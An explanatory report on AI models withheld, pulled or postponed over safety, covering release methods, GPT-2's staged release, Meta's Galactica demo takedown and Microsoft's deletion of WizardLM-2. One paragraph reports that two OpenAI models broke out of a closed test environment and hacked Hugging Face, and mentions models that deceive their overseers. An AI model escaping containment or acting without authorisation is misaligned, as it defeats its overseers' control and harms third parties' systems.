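# AI models withheld, postponed or withdrawn over safety concerns

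## Ways of releasing a model and ways of holding one back

Since 2022, companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have several times held back a model, citing safety. Some took down a model that people were already using. Others described a model publicly but declined to release it, or postponed or cancelled a planned launch. The cases run from Galactica, a model for scientific writing whose public demo Meta took down in November 2022, to decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, made in late 2026. The dangers include cloned voices, invented facts and computer break-ins. A standing objection to such decisions is that somebody else will soon release the same thing, so holding a model back achieves little. The strength of this objection depends on exactly what the developer held back and what the other party released.

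### What a developer can still undo

The core of a modern AI model is its weights, a very large set of numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model, so forms of release differ mainly in who holds a copy. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges these forms on a scale from fully closed to fully open.

In the most closed form of release, a developer publishes only a paper or an announcement, and nobody outside can use the model. Google introduced its image generator Imagen this way, and DeepMind did the same with its language model Gopher. The developer can still choose any other form of release later. It cannot undo the publication of a paper, however, and a detailed account of the training makes it easier for others to build a copy.

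A developer can also give access to a few chosen partners, such as universities or security firms. It can close their accounts if they use the model on its own servers, but if they receive the weights, it can rely only on a contract and their good faith. Solaiman notes that no developer can fully monitor whether partners share a screen or a password, or pass the file on. Weights can also leak before their planned release. In 2022 Stability AI opened its image generator Stable Diffusion as a service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

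A public demo lets anyone try the model through a website or an app. The model is hosted, meaning that it runs on the developer's or a provider's machines, and users see only their inputs and its outputs. The developer can watch for abuse, fix a fault for every user at once, or switch the model off, but cannot recall the text, pictures or recordings that people have already made with it.

A developer keeps much the same control when it sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' own software send requests to the model. OpenAI first released its language model GPT-3 this way. The developer can cap the number of requests and cut off a customer. Some APIs also allow fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the customer chooses, and the developer then has less control than it appears to have. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*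 (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers can use fine-tuning to override a model's safety training even when the model never leaves its developer's servers.

Developers lose control of a model when they release open weights, which anyone can download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers post models and code, can delete their own copies, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) this makes access considerably harder for casual users. A determined person can still find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. Nor can the developer make anyone install a repaired version. Safety training offers little protection, since retraining the model on a small number of harmful examples is enough to undo it, and whoever does so can post the altered model for people without the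 skill to do it themselves. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so the danger from these models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Developers accept the loss of control because open weights have large benefits. Researchers can examine the model directly, users can keep private data on their own machines, and small language communities can adapt a model that no company would adapt for them.

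A developer may also publish the training data and code. This matters a great deal to researchers but changes little about what the developer can undo, because it already can't recall the weights. Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can't close it again. This is a good argument for starting closed when in doubt, but it doesn't help a developer decide how long to keep the model closed.

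### Withheld, pulled, postponed, shelved

A developer *withholds* a model when it describes the model in public without releasing it, or opens it only to users the developer chooses, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. A developer *pulls* a model when it releases the model and then withdraws it, as Meta did with the Galactica demo. A developer *postpones* a model when it delays the planned release for safety work, as the Chinese company Z.ai did in August 2026 when it put off releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks. A developer *shelves* a model when it permanently cancels the planned release of that version, as OpenAI did with one of its Astra models.

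Withdrawing a hosted model ends its use, but when Microsoft deleted the weights of WizardLM-2 hours after releasing them, any copy already downloaded kept working. Postponing a model can also overlap with withholding it. During its two-week delay, GLM-5.3 was open only to selected security partners while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws, yet it wrote on the download page for *GLM-5.3* that this ability had "developed faster than we expected". The delay counts as a postponement because Z.ai gave a release date. If a developer gives no date, the model is withheld for as long as the delay lasts.

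### GPT-2, February to November 2019

The precedent for most of these practices is GPT-2, a language model that predates all the cases in this report. OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced it on 14 February 2019. It was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could continue for a page or more in coherent prose, but on familiar topics only about half its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam. OpenAI therefore published a paper and the smallest of four versions, but withheld the larger ones, the training data and the training code.

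In the same announcement, OpenAI conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many groups would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications of such systems. Over the next nine months it released the other versions one by one, which it called staged release.

| Month (2019) | Version released, by number of weights | Readers' credibility score, out of 10 |
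|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from a survey by Cornell University, one of four research partners that studied the model before its full release. Under the terms described in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), a partner could not pass the model on, had to report to OpenAI every four weeks, and had to submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies, another partner, showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught only about 95% of the largest model's text, too little to rely on alone. But that model's text was barely more credible than the next largest version's,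 and OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It released the full model on 5 November (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019).

The finding about misuse is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI had watched public forums, where spammers might discuss their plans but governments and skilled criminals would not. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. The largest version was also not yet public, so the lack of discussion about it on those forums is little evidence of how people would have used it.

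By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Two master's students at Brown University released theirs that month. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) describes this copy of the full-size model, which required about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and no previous experience with language models. By November models larger than GPT-2 were also public. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give later developers a complete example of a staged release. Whether the original caution was justified is still disputed, even between OpenAI and its former head of policy research (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

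### The reasons developers give

OpenAI worried about misuse of GPT-2, in which the model works as intended but someone uses it to deceive or attack people. Misuse is the reason for most decisions to withhold a model, including those about voice cloning and Claude Mythos Preview. The objection about rivals is also strongest for misuse, since a spammer can use a rival's model instead.

A developer may instead object to what the model produces for ordinary users, such as false statements or harmful advice. This was the problem with Galactica. Rival models matter little in such cases, because a company that finds its product invents facts has a reason to withdraw it whether or not other products do the same.

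Developers sometimes hold back a model for procedural reasons. Microsoft's team withdrew WizardLM-2 because the team had skipped a required internal test, though the test might have found nothing. Procedural problems should be the quickest to resolve, because the developer can run the test and act on the result.

The newest reason for holding a model back is that the model itself takes unauthorised actions or deceives the people in charge of it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. One of the two was not yet public, according to *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026). Keeping such a model from customers therefore removes only part of the danger, because it can also do harm during the developer's own testing.

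Several companies have written down in advance what would stop a release, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists their policies. Meta's forbids the release of a model in its "High" risk tier and stops development at "Critical". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards at "High" and a halt to further development at "Critical" until the safeguards meet a stricter standard. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protections as capabilities become more dangerous. These policies concentrate on a few severe risks, mainly weapons and cyberattacks, and the report notes that they give less attention to harms such as non-consensual sexual images. A decision about a model that imitates faces or voices may therefore depend on little more than the company's judgement at the time.

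All of these are stated reasons. Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property among companies' reasons for withholding parts of a system, and outsiders can seldom tell how much each reason mattered.

### When the same ability appears elsewhere

Testing the claim that a withheld model "appeared elsewhere anyway" requires a definition of an equivalent. Another system counts as one if it has the ability that caused the concern and the public can use or download it. The lag is the number of months from the decision to hold a model back to the first equivalent, and it is negative if the equivalent came first. For GPT-2 the lag was about six months, from the announcement in February 2019 to August, when Brown students released the weights of their copy. The copy predicted text about as well as the original on most of the datasets they tried, so it is a fair match.

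How far a model lags behind its competitors can depend on which ability is tested. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. Overall, it was similar to a model OpenAI had released six months earlier, but in hacking it was similar to one Anthropic had released only four months earlier. The four-month lag is the more relevant figure for anyone worried about hacking.

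*Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release from access. Release concerns whether a system is available and to whom, while access also depends on the resources needed to use it, how easy it is to use, and how useful it is. A model that is free to download but needs a rack of expensive processors may reach fewer people than one offered through a website for a monthly fee.

Suppose a company announces in January a model that can name the street where a holiday photograph was taken, but withholds it because stalkers would want it. A competitor starts selling the same ability as a paid service in April, and a university group posts weights for a model that can do it in December of the following year. The lag before the ability is available to the public is three months if a paid service counts, and 23 months if only downloadable weights do. By the first measure, the company seems to have gained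 very little. But for the 20 months between the two releases, a stalker has to go through a business that can refuse the search, close the account and give its records to the police. The three-month figure is fair if the company was otherwise about to open a paid service of its own, and the 23-month figure is fair if it was about to post the weights.

Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a planned release would add to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If a good equivalent is already out, the marginal risk may be close to zero. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small additions can build up over successive releases into a large increase in total risk, even when each one looks acceptable by itself. A short lag can therefore show that one company's restraint gained little time, but it doesn't show that the release that ended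 the lag was harmless.

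## Meta's Galactica demo, taken down in November 2022

A team at Meta AI built Galactica, a language model trained mostly on scientific papers, because scientists were producing more papers than anyone could read. In May 2022, researchers submitted an average of 516 papers a day to arXiv, a website for sharing work before peer review. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) argued in *Galactica* that search engines only point readers to documents, whereas a language model might combine the documents' contents into a literature review, encyclopaedia entry or lecture notes.

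### References, formulas and test scores

Meta published five versions of Galactica, ranging from 125 million to 120 billion parameters (roughly, weights). The training text contained 106 billion tokens, which are words and word fragments. About 48 million papers made up 83% of it. Most of the rest was code, encyclopaedias and other reference works, with very little of the ordinary web text that other language models relied on.

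The team put every citation in the training papers into one format, with the cited paper's title and an author's surname between an opening and a closing marker. A user could then type a sentence, add the opening marker and have the model supply the reference. The team also tried code numbers but chose titles, which led to more correct references. In the smaller versions of the model, titles were also more likely to lead to papers that do not exist.

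The team represented formulas in LaTeX, the typesetting code scientists use for equations. They split numbers into single digits and most expressions into single symbols, so the model processed 737 as 7, 3, 7 rather than as one unit. The team also enclosed worked solutions in a special tag, which users could add to a question to make the model write out intermediate steps before the answer.

Galactica's results on scientific tests were good for 2022. Its largest version wrote 68.2% of 434 well-known equations correctly when given their names, compared with 49.0% for the latest GPT-3. It solved 20.4% of the competition problems in MATH, compared with 8.8% for Google's PaLM, a model more than four times as large. Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on LaTeX, solved 33.6%.

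To test Galactica's references, the team took passages from arXiv papers that it had kept out of the training text, cut each one off just before a citation, and had the model fill the gap. The largest version named the right paper 36.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best search tool tested. This was a real advance, but nearly two in three references were still wrong. The score does not separate wrong references to real papers from invented ones. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Galactica scored 26% and Meta's general-purpose model OPT scored 21%. Taylor and colleagues concluded that poor training text could not be the only reason language models do badly on that test, since they had chosen Galactica's carefully.

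### How a model invents a reference

A language model produces text one token at a time. It computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, which had about 50,000 entries in Galactica's case, based on all the text so far. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. No step in this process involves looking anything up or checking whether a sentence is true.

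If a user types "In this paper we use ResNet method" and then the opening marker for a reference, the model completes the title correctly. ResNet is a design for image-recognition software, and so many papers cite it in nearly the same words that one title is far more probable than any other.

If the sentence is about an enzyme that only a handful of people have studied, the training text contains few references that follow a sentence like it, perhaps none. The software still calculates a probability for every token, but the probabilities are spread over many words that are common in the titles of biochemistry papers. It picks a suitable first word, then a second that fits the first, and so on to the end of the title. Each choice is reasonable, but the finished title may not belong to any paper. A surname comes next, and the most likely surnames are those of people who publish in the field,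 so a real scientist can be named as the author of a paper that does not exist. The software is also unlikely to leave the reference blank, because published papers almost never do.

Researchers call such inventions hallucinations. The Hugging Face download page for the largest version, *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, carries a warning that training on good academic text does not prevent them, "especially for less popular and less cited scientific concepts".

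The confident style has a similar explanation. Nearly every paper and encyclopaedia entry uses the same assured tone, so the model is trained on millions of examples of that tone and perhaps two or three of a particular fact. It can therefore reproduce the tone even when it lacks the facts. An absurd heading makes this worse. The most probable text after an encyclopaedia title is an article about the subject, since encyclopaedias seldom print an entry to say that its subject does not exist.

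### From launch to takedown, 15 to 17 November

Meta opened a public demo of Galactica on 15 November 2022, and within hours scientists were posting its mistakes on social media. One user asked whether vaccines cause autism. The reply, reproduced in Kozminski University's *Meta's largest AI model shut down after 2 days* (2022), was that they do not, then that they do, then that the answer was no. Another user obtained a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass, according to Gizmodo, which also found racist statements in the demo's output. The demo could produce an article on the history of bears in space as easily as one on the speed of light. A passage from MIT Technology Review that a reader posted under Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online* notes that anyone can tell the bear article is false, but a reader who does not know the subject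 may miss an error about a protein.

Meta took the demo down on 17 November. CNET's *Meta Trained an AI on 48M Science Papers* (2022) said the demo lasted two days, and MIT Technology Review's *Why Meta's latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022) said three. Both counts are defensible, because the demo ran for about 48 hours across three calendar dates.

*Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reported that the team described the closure as a pause and said researchers could still use the models. A Meta spokesperson said that Galactica "is not a source of truth" but a research experiment. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained in a tweet, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

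Accounts differ on why Meta took the demo down. LeCun said the team had been "so distraught by the vitriol on Twitter". Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat (*What Meta learned from Galactica*, 2023) that Meta had acted "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". Both may be true, but only Pineau's is a safety reason, and she gave it a year after the event.

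Meta took down only the demo website. It could not have recalled the model's weights, and it did not try to stop their distribution. In mid-2026 Hugging Face still offered the largest version under a non-commercial licence and recorded 701 downloads in a month. PyPI, a catalogue of free software, still listed a package for running all five sizes. The largest needs a single server with powerful graphics chips, which many universities have. Researchers have since trained the 30-billion-parameter version further for work in geoscience.

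Because the weights stayed up, anyone with the skill and hardware to run the model could still mass-produce fake papers. Closing the demo cut off casual visitors who had neither, and who were also the most likely to take the model's output at face value. If Meta's aim was the one Pineau gave, this was a sensible way to pursue it, though it would have been a poor response to deliberate misuse.

### The argument over the demo

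Much of the anger was about how Meta had advertised Galactica. Its publicity promised that the model could "summarize academic papers, solve math problems, generate Wiki articles" and more. On launch day LeCun tweeted that it would turn a typed prompt into a paper "with relevant references, formulas, and everything". MIT Technology Review, as quoted by the blogger Hasnain, saw the same naivety in Meta's handling of Galactica as in Microsoft's handling of its chatbot Tay. Microsoft shut Tay down in 2016 after 16 hours on Twitter because users had turned it into a source of racist abuse.

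Other critics worried about how people would use the tool. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, feared scientific papers that looked authoritative but were nonsense. *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (Snoswell and Burgess, 2022) raised the concern that fake papers would add to peer reviewers' workload. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, called on Meta to add filters against misuse and told CNET that Meta's AI division, unlike DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, had no safety team.

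Meta's defenders replied that the company had been open about the faults. Taylor and colleagues had written that any product would first need a way to verify the model's output, and the download page advised against production use without safeguards. Defenders also compared Galactica to driver assistance, which helps the driver without driving the car, a comparison that also appeared in the Slashdot discussion. According to *Artists Rebel Against AI, One Weird Trick Beats Go Model*, LeCun argued that people had been predicting the misuse of language models for some time and that little of it had appeared. In *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, supported the technical work but would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the demo opened, though he conceded that the field had no robust way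 of weighing benefit against harm.

The warnings are the weaker part of the defence. People told that a tool writes papers with relevant references will expect the references to exist, and a general caution about errors doesn't help them tell which ones do. LeCun's point about harm is harder to dismiss, because users had noticed the errors themselves in the examples that circulated, and none of those examples shows a reader who was fooled. But a demo that ran for two days was unlikely to produce such evidence, so its absence is weak support for either side.

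### ChatGPT, thirteen days later

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Like Galactica, it gave eloquent, confident answers that were false, as users soon found. Unlike Meta, OpenAI kept its model online, and it had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, according to VentureBeat.

One difference was that OpenAI had promised less than Meta. In its announcement, OpenAI said that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but incorrect answers and that fixing this was "challenging". OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers, so it refused some harmful requests and sometimes objected to false premises, whereas Galactica would write an article under almost any heading. Meta also had to contend with its reputation. One Slashdot commenter blamed the company for creating a world of fake news and said it should live with the consequences.

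What people used each model for probably mattered most. Galactica's first users were scientists who tried it on their own subjects, where they could recognise errors at once, and a reference tool that makes up references fails at its purpose. People asked ChatGPT for poems, emails and party ideas as well as facts, and for many of those requests made-up content does no harm. Pineau said the gap between what people expected of Galactica and what the research could do "was too big", and added that a year later hallucinations would hardly have been news.

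Closing the demo didn't keep any new ability from the public, even for those 13 days, because the weights stayed up and OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, which could write false science just as fluently. The episode did change how Meta released its next major language model, Llama, in February 2023. Researchers had to fill in a form to get the weights, and LeCun gave the reaction to Galactica as the reason: "people threw vitriol at our face". Restricting the weights was an odd response, since the outcry in November had been about a public website and its advertising and had hardly touched on who could download the model. Within about a week of Llama's release, somebody leaked its weights through the message board 4chan.

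### Fake references and the flood at arXiv

By 2026 there was enough evidence to test the critics' fears, at least in part. Researchers at Columbia University checked 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to work that does not exist and published the results in *The Lancet*. ChatAI, a news site, gives their figures:

| Period | Papers with fake references |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
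| First weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The share of papers containing a fake reference rose tenfold in about three years, to one in 277, and the study linked the rise to the spread of AI writing tools. According to earlier research that ChatAI cites, between 30% and 69% of the biomedical references that language models write are invented. If many authors were pasting in such references unchecked, far more papers should contain a fake, so it seems that most authors either check them or get their references some other way. The kind of harm that was feared has occurred, but so far it has damaged the published record less than Ng's phrase for the risk, "large-scale fakery", would suggest.

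Galactica can account for very little of this, since it gets a few hundred downloads a month, while ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users by late 2023.

The number of papers has changed far more. Monthly submissions to arXiv doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two, to 40,363 in September 2026. ChatGPT came out almost two years before the steeper climb began, which suggests that the surge depended on more capable tools than the early chatbots. These totals do not show how many of the papers AI wrote. Scientists also use AI to analyse data and write code, and some of the growth must be ordinary research that now takes less time.

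In autumn 2025, arXiv stopped taking computer-science review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them, because language models had made such papers "fast and easy to write", according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. In May 2026, it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. The evidence must be "incontrovertible", and CERN Courier (2026) lists citations to non-existent papers as one example. Research-integrity experts approved of the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026).

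On 1 October 2026 arXiv went further and limited each submitter to two new papers a month, with at most three active at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, presented the cap as a stopgap. Before AI, practical limits restricted how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and the volunteers who screen submissions only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded them. September's papers had generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many poor papers, which can delay other people's work by days or weeks.

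ArXiv complained about "thin papers of narrow scope", single studies split into several articles, and dense AI-written text. Most of this is very different from the crushed-glass study. Galactica's critics had worried mainly that readers would believe false science, but at arXiv the pressure has fallen on the people who screen papers, much as Snoswell and Burgess had feared for peer reviewers. Avasthi (2026) objects that even rejected papers count towards the cap, and that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how many hours volunteers can spare rather than on how much science people are doing.

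ArXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, the cap's first month and another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large group can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) predicted the day after the announcement. If Dietterich is right that a small number of authors are responsible for the worst of the surge, the cap could still save moderators a good deal of work even as the total keeps rising.

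## Microsoft's WizardLM-2, deleted hours after release

In April 2024 Microsoft tried to take back the weights of WizardLM-2, a family of language models it had already published, but couldn't. Meta, by contrast, had left the Galactica weights online when it closed the demo.

### Three models and their training data

A team of China-based researchers at Microsoft Research Asia announced three versions of WizardLM-2, called 8x22B, 70B and 7B. The team had fine-tuned all three from other companies' open weights. The largest, with 141 billion parameters, was fine-tuned from Mixtral 8x22B, which the French company Mistral AI had released the week before. The 70B version carried the licence of Meta's Llama 2, according to LLM Reference's *WizardLM-2 70B*.

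To fine-tune a chat model, developers need many examples of instructions with good answers, and people are slow at writing hard instructions. The team's earlier paper, *WizardLM* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), used a language model to write them instead. In its method, Evol-Instruct, the language model rewrites a simple instruction into progressively harder ones. "Suggest a dinner" might become a request for a dinner for six without nuts, and then for one that also costs under £20 and takes 40 minutes.

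For WizardLM-2 the researchers automated more of this. A second language model looked for failures in the rewritten instructions and improved the rewriting method. The team also ran simulated contests between models, which it called Arena Learning. *WizardLM ArenaLearning* (2024) explains that the results showed where the model in training was weak, and that the team used the stronger models' answers to improve its training data. On Hugging Face's *WizardLM Team* page, the researchers described the whole system as "fully AI powered" and argued that the supply of human text was running out. People can read only a little of the data such a system produces, which is a good reason to test the finished model carefully.

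The team called the largest version of WizardLM-2 highly competitive with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3, then among the best closed models, based on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades a chatbot's answers. In a comparison using human preferences, the same version came slightly behind a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and well ahead of Command R Plus, a leading open model. The team had run both comparisons itself, and the paper giving the details was still "upcoming".

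### From release to apology, 15 and 16 April

The team's announcement is dated Monday 15 April 2024, but Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, which quotes the news site The Information, gives the day as Tuesday. Time zones may explain the difference. An archived copy of the release post, linked from Hugging Face, dates from 22:12 Universal Time on Monday, when it was already Tuesday morning in Beijing.

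Microsoft deleted the models from Hugging Face and GitHub within hours of release. The team apologised on X on 16 April, in a post that Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) reproduces. They wrote that they had not released a model for months and were "unfamiliar with the new release process". They said they had "accidentally missed" one required item, toxicity testing, and were completing it quickly. They promised to release the models again afterwards, according to Teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing*. Microsoft declined to comment to the news site 404 Media.

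The team should have had approval from Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board, according to The Information's report, as quoted on Slashdot. An employee said the board had to approve every AI model before publication and tested whether a model would do harmful things, such as create violent or disturbing content.

Six months earlier, Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) had described the board differently, as a joint board with OpenAI whose processes date from 2021. The board reviews frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, when they cross agreed capability thresholds. Teams from both companies prepare documents on a model's risks and tests for the board to examine, as they did for GPT-4. A fine-tuned version of Mixtral is not an obvious candidate for such a review. Microsoft may have widened the board's remit by April 2024, which would fit the team's mention of a "new"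 process, or the employee may have been using the board's name for Microsoft's internal reviews in general.

Somebody at Microsoft may have bypassed the board before. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. A Microsoft spokesperson denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, according to the NZ Herald's version of the article. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says The New Yorker supported Kokotajlo's account in April 2026, after more than 100 interviews, and added that OpenAI had advised against the test. If that account is right, Microsoft went ahead knowingly in India, whereas the WizardLM team said it had forgotten.

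### What toxicity testing measures

Toxicity here means hate speech, severe insults, threats, profanity and similar language. A tester gives the model many prompts designed to provoke such language. A second program, trained on people's judgements, scores each reply. On one widely used scale from 0 to 1, a score above 0.5 means that at least half of readers would find the text toxic. The tester reports the share of replies that pass.

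The toxicity test covers only a small part of what "safety" usually means. A model can pass it while inventing facts or giving polite, accurate instructions for making a bomb.

OctoAI, a company that ran open models for paying customers, had put WizardLM-2 8x22B on its service just before the deletion. That same week, without waiting for Microsoft's results, it published a toxicity test of the model by Vijil, a company that sells such tests. Vijil used 9,900 prompts in nine categories, choosing the most provocative in each from a public research collection, a model built to attack chatbots, and human experts. It ran the same prompts on the base model that Microsoft's team had started from and on Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an older and smaller Mistral model already tuned for chat.

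| Type of prompt | Prompts | WizardLM-2 8x22B, % passed | Base Mixtral 8x22B, % passed | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, % passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 2,850 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial attacks | 50 | 96.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Flirtation | 1,000 | 99.4 | 93.0 | 99.3 |
| Identity attacks | 1,000 | 100 | 86.8 | 99.0 |
| Insult | 1,000 | 96.5 | 75.6 | 95.4 |
| Profanity | 1,000 | 96.4 | 79.6 | 96.4 |
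| Severe toxicity | 1,000 | 97.4 | 79.8 | 96.8 |
| Sexually explicit | 1,000 | 99.3 | 93.7 | 99.5 |
| Threat | 1,000 | 100 | 96.6 | 100 |
| Mean of the rows | | 98.3 | 89.5 | 98.5 |

WizardLM-2 and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct probably scored about the same overall. OctoAI printed a much lower overall score for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, 92.93, but the model's nine scores average 98.5, so the printed figure is probably a mistake. The pass rates work out to 112 toxic replies from WizardLM-2, 136 from Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and 949 from the base model. Comparing WizardLM-2 with the base model makes it look somewhat better than it should, because a base model only continues text and has not yet been trained to behave like an assistant.

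Both companies stood to gain from a good result. OctoAI was offering customers a model that its developer had just withdrawn, and the post ended by inviting readers to try it and to ask about Vijil's service. Still, the design was reasonable, and the scores are detailed enough for a reader to catch the error in the total. The scores are good evidence that WizardLM-2 was no worse than an ordinary open chat model of the time.

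Although WizardLM-2 seldom turned abusive when provoked, a later test found that it often produced toxic text on request. Narayan, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Probing AI Safety with Source Code*, explicitly told several models to make a piece of text more toxic, and counted the worst of five attempts. WizardLM-2 produced toxic text for 46.2% of the inputs, Mixtral 8x7B for 38.4% and GPT-4 Turbo for none. WizardLM-2 was not unusual even on this test, since the much newer DeepSeek V3 reached 76.7%. Whether WizardLM-2 would have passed Microsoft's own test therefore depends on which kind of prompt Microsoft used, which it has not published.

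### Why deletion did not work

In the usual 16-bit format, the largest model takes up about 280 gigabytes. Downloading it takes several hours on a good home connection and a few minutes on a fast link in a data centre, so people had enough time to download it before the deletion.

Deleting the files from Microsoft's accounts broke only the official links. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported within days that people with copies had uploaded them again to the same two sites. Android Authority found that even the WizardLM channel on Discord, a chat service, linked to a list of copies. The withdrawal also drew attention to the model. OctoAI described Reddit users clamouring for it, presuming it to be toxic.

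One of these copies, on Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* page, still has the team's original description and links to a copy of the 7B version. Hugging Face counted 9,808 downloads of this copy in one month, about 14 times the figure for the largest Galactica model in mid-2026. The 70B version may never have become public, since LLM Reference lists the status of its weights as unknown.

Microsoft had no legal means of recalling the copies either. It had released the largest model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, alter and share the material. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) uses WizardLM-2 as an example. A developer can take down its own copy of material released under such a licence, but it can't withdraw the permission or stop other people from sharing the material.

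Gagnon and colleagues propose a new kind of licence that a developer could revoke in good faith, for everyone at once, after giving users time to switch (30 days in their example). Companies hosting WizardLM-2 would mostly have complied, because they have lawyers and customers. Revocation would have had little effect on anonymous downloaders, and Gagnon and colleagues accept that it is unlikely to reach every copy. It is also unclear whether Microsoft could have used such a clause, because the proposal is meant for models with demonstrable problems and Microsoft had established only that it had not run a test.

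Hosting companies could lawfully keep serving the model. OctoAI kept it up as an "experimental" model under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", Together AI ran the copy that Narayan and colleagues tested in 2025, and Featherless AI listed another. For people without expensive hardware, these services mattered more than the downloads. OSAI Index's *WizardLM* page also links to a version packaged for Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. The last commercial provider on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hosting companies, stopped serving the model on 18 November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* page. That was 31 months after Microsoft deleted it, so the model's age is a likelier reason than anything Microsoft had done.

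If WizardLM-2 had run only on Microsoft's servers, the company could have ended its use completely, as OpenAI did with a faulty ChatGPT update in 2025. Microsoft later had the same trouble withdrawing VibeVoice, an open speech model.

### The release that never came back

There is no sign that Microsoft ever kept its promise to release WizardLM-2 again. Ten months later, the team's Hugging Face page still showed the original announcement and no second release. The researchers continued their work, and in July 2024 they published their account of Arena Learning and announced a paper on the automated rewriting method, which they said they had used for WizardLM-2.

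The silence led to other explanations. Some Slashdot readers guessed that the model had a serious hidden defect. Others guessed that it had said something about Chinese politics that Microsoft could not tolerate because its researchers worked in Beijing. None offered evidence. A hidden defect seems unlikely, because thousands of people have had the weights and could have looked for one, and the toxicity results were ordinary. The political theory is hard to rule out, but the only support for it is the team's location.

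A third possibility is that Microsoft broke its promise to release the model again because copies were already widely available. A second release would have drawn more attention to an embarrassing mistake and given the public almost nothing new. That would explain the decision even if the model passed its test, but it is also a guess.

### Was the missed test a formality?

The available figures suggest that Microsoft's deletion protected nobody. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus in favour of judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what already exists. Base Mixtral 8x22B, which produced more than eight times as many toxic replies as WizardLM-2 in Vijil's test, had been available to download for about a week before WizardLM-2 was released. Mistral also released its own chat version of Mixtral 8x22B in the same week as the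 deletion. The step the WizardLM team had forgotten could therefore seem like a formality.

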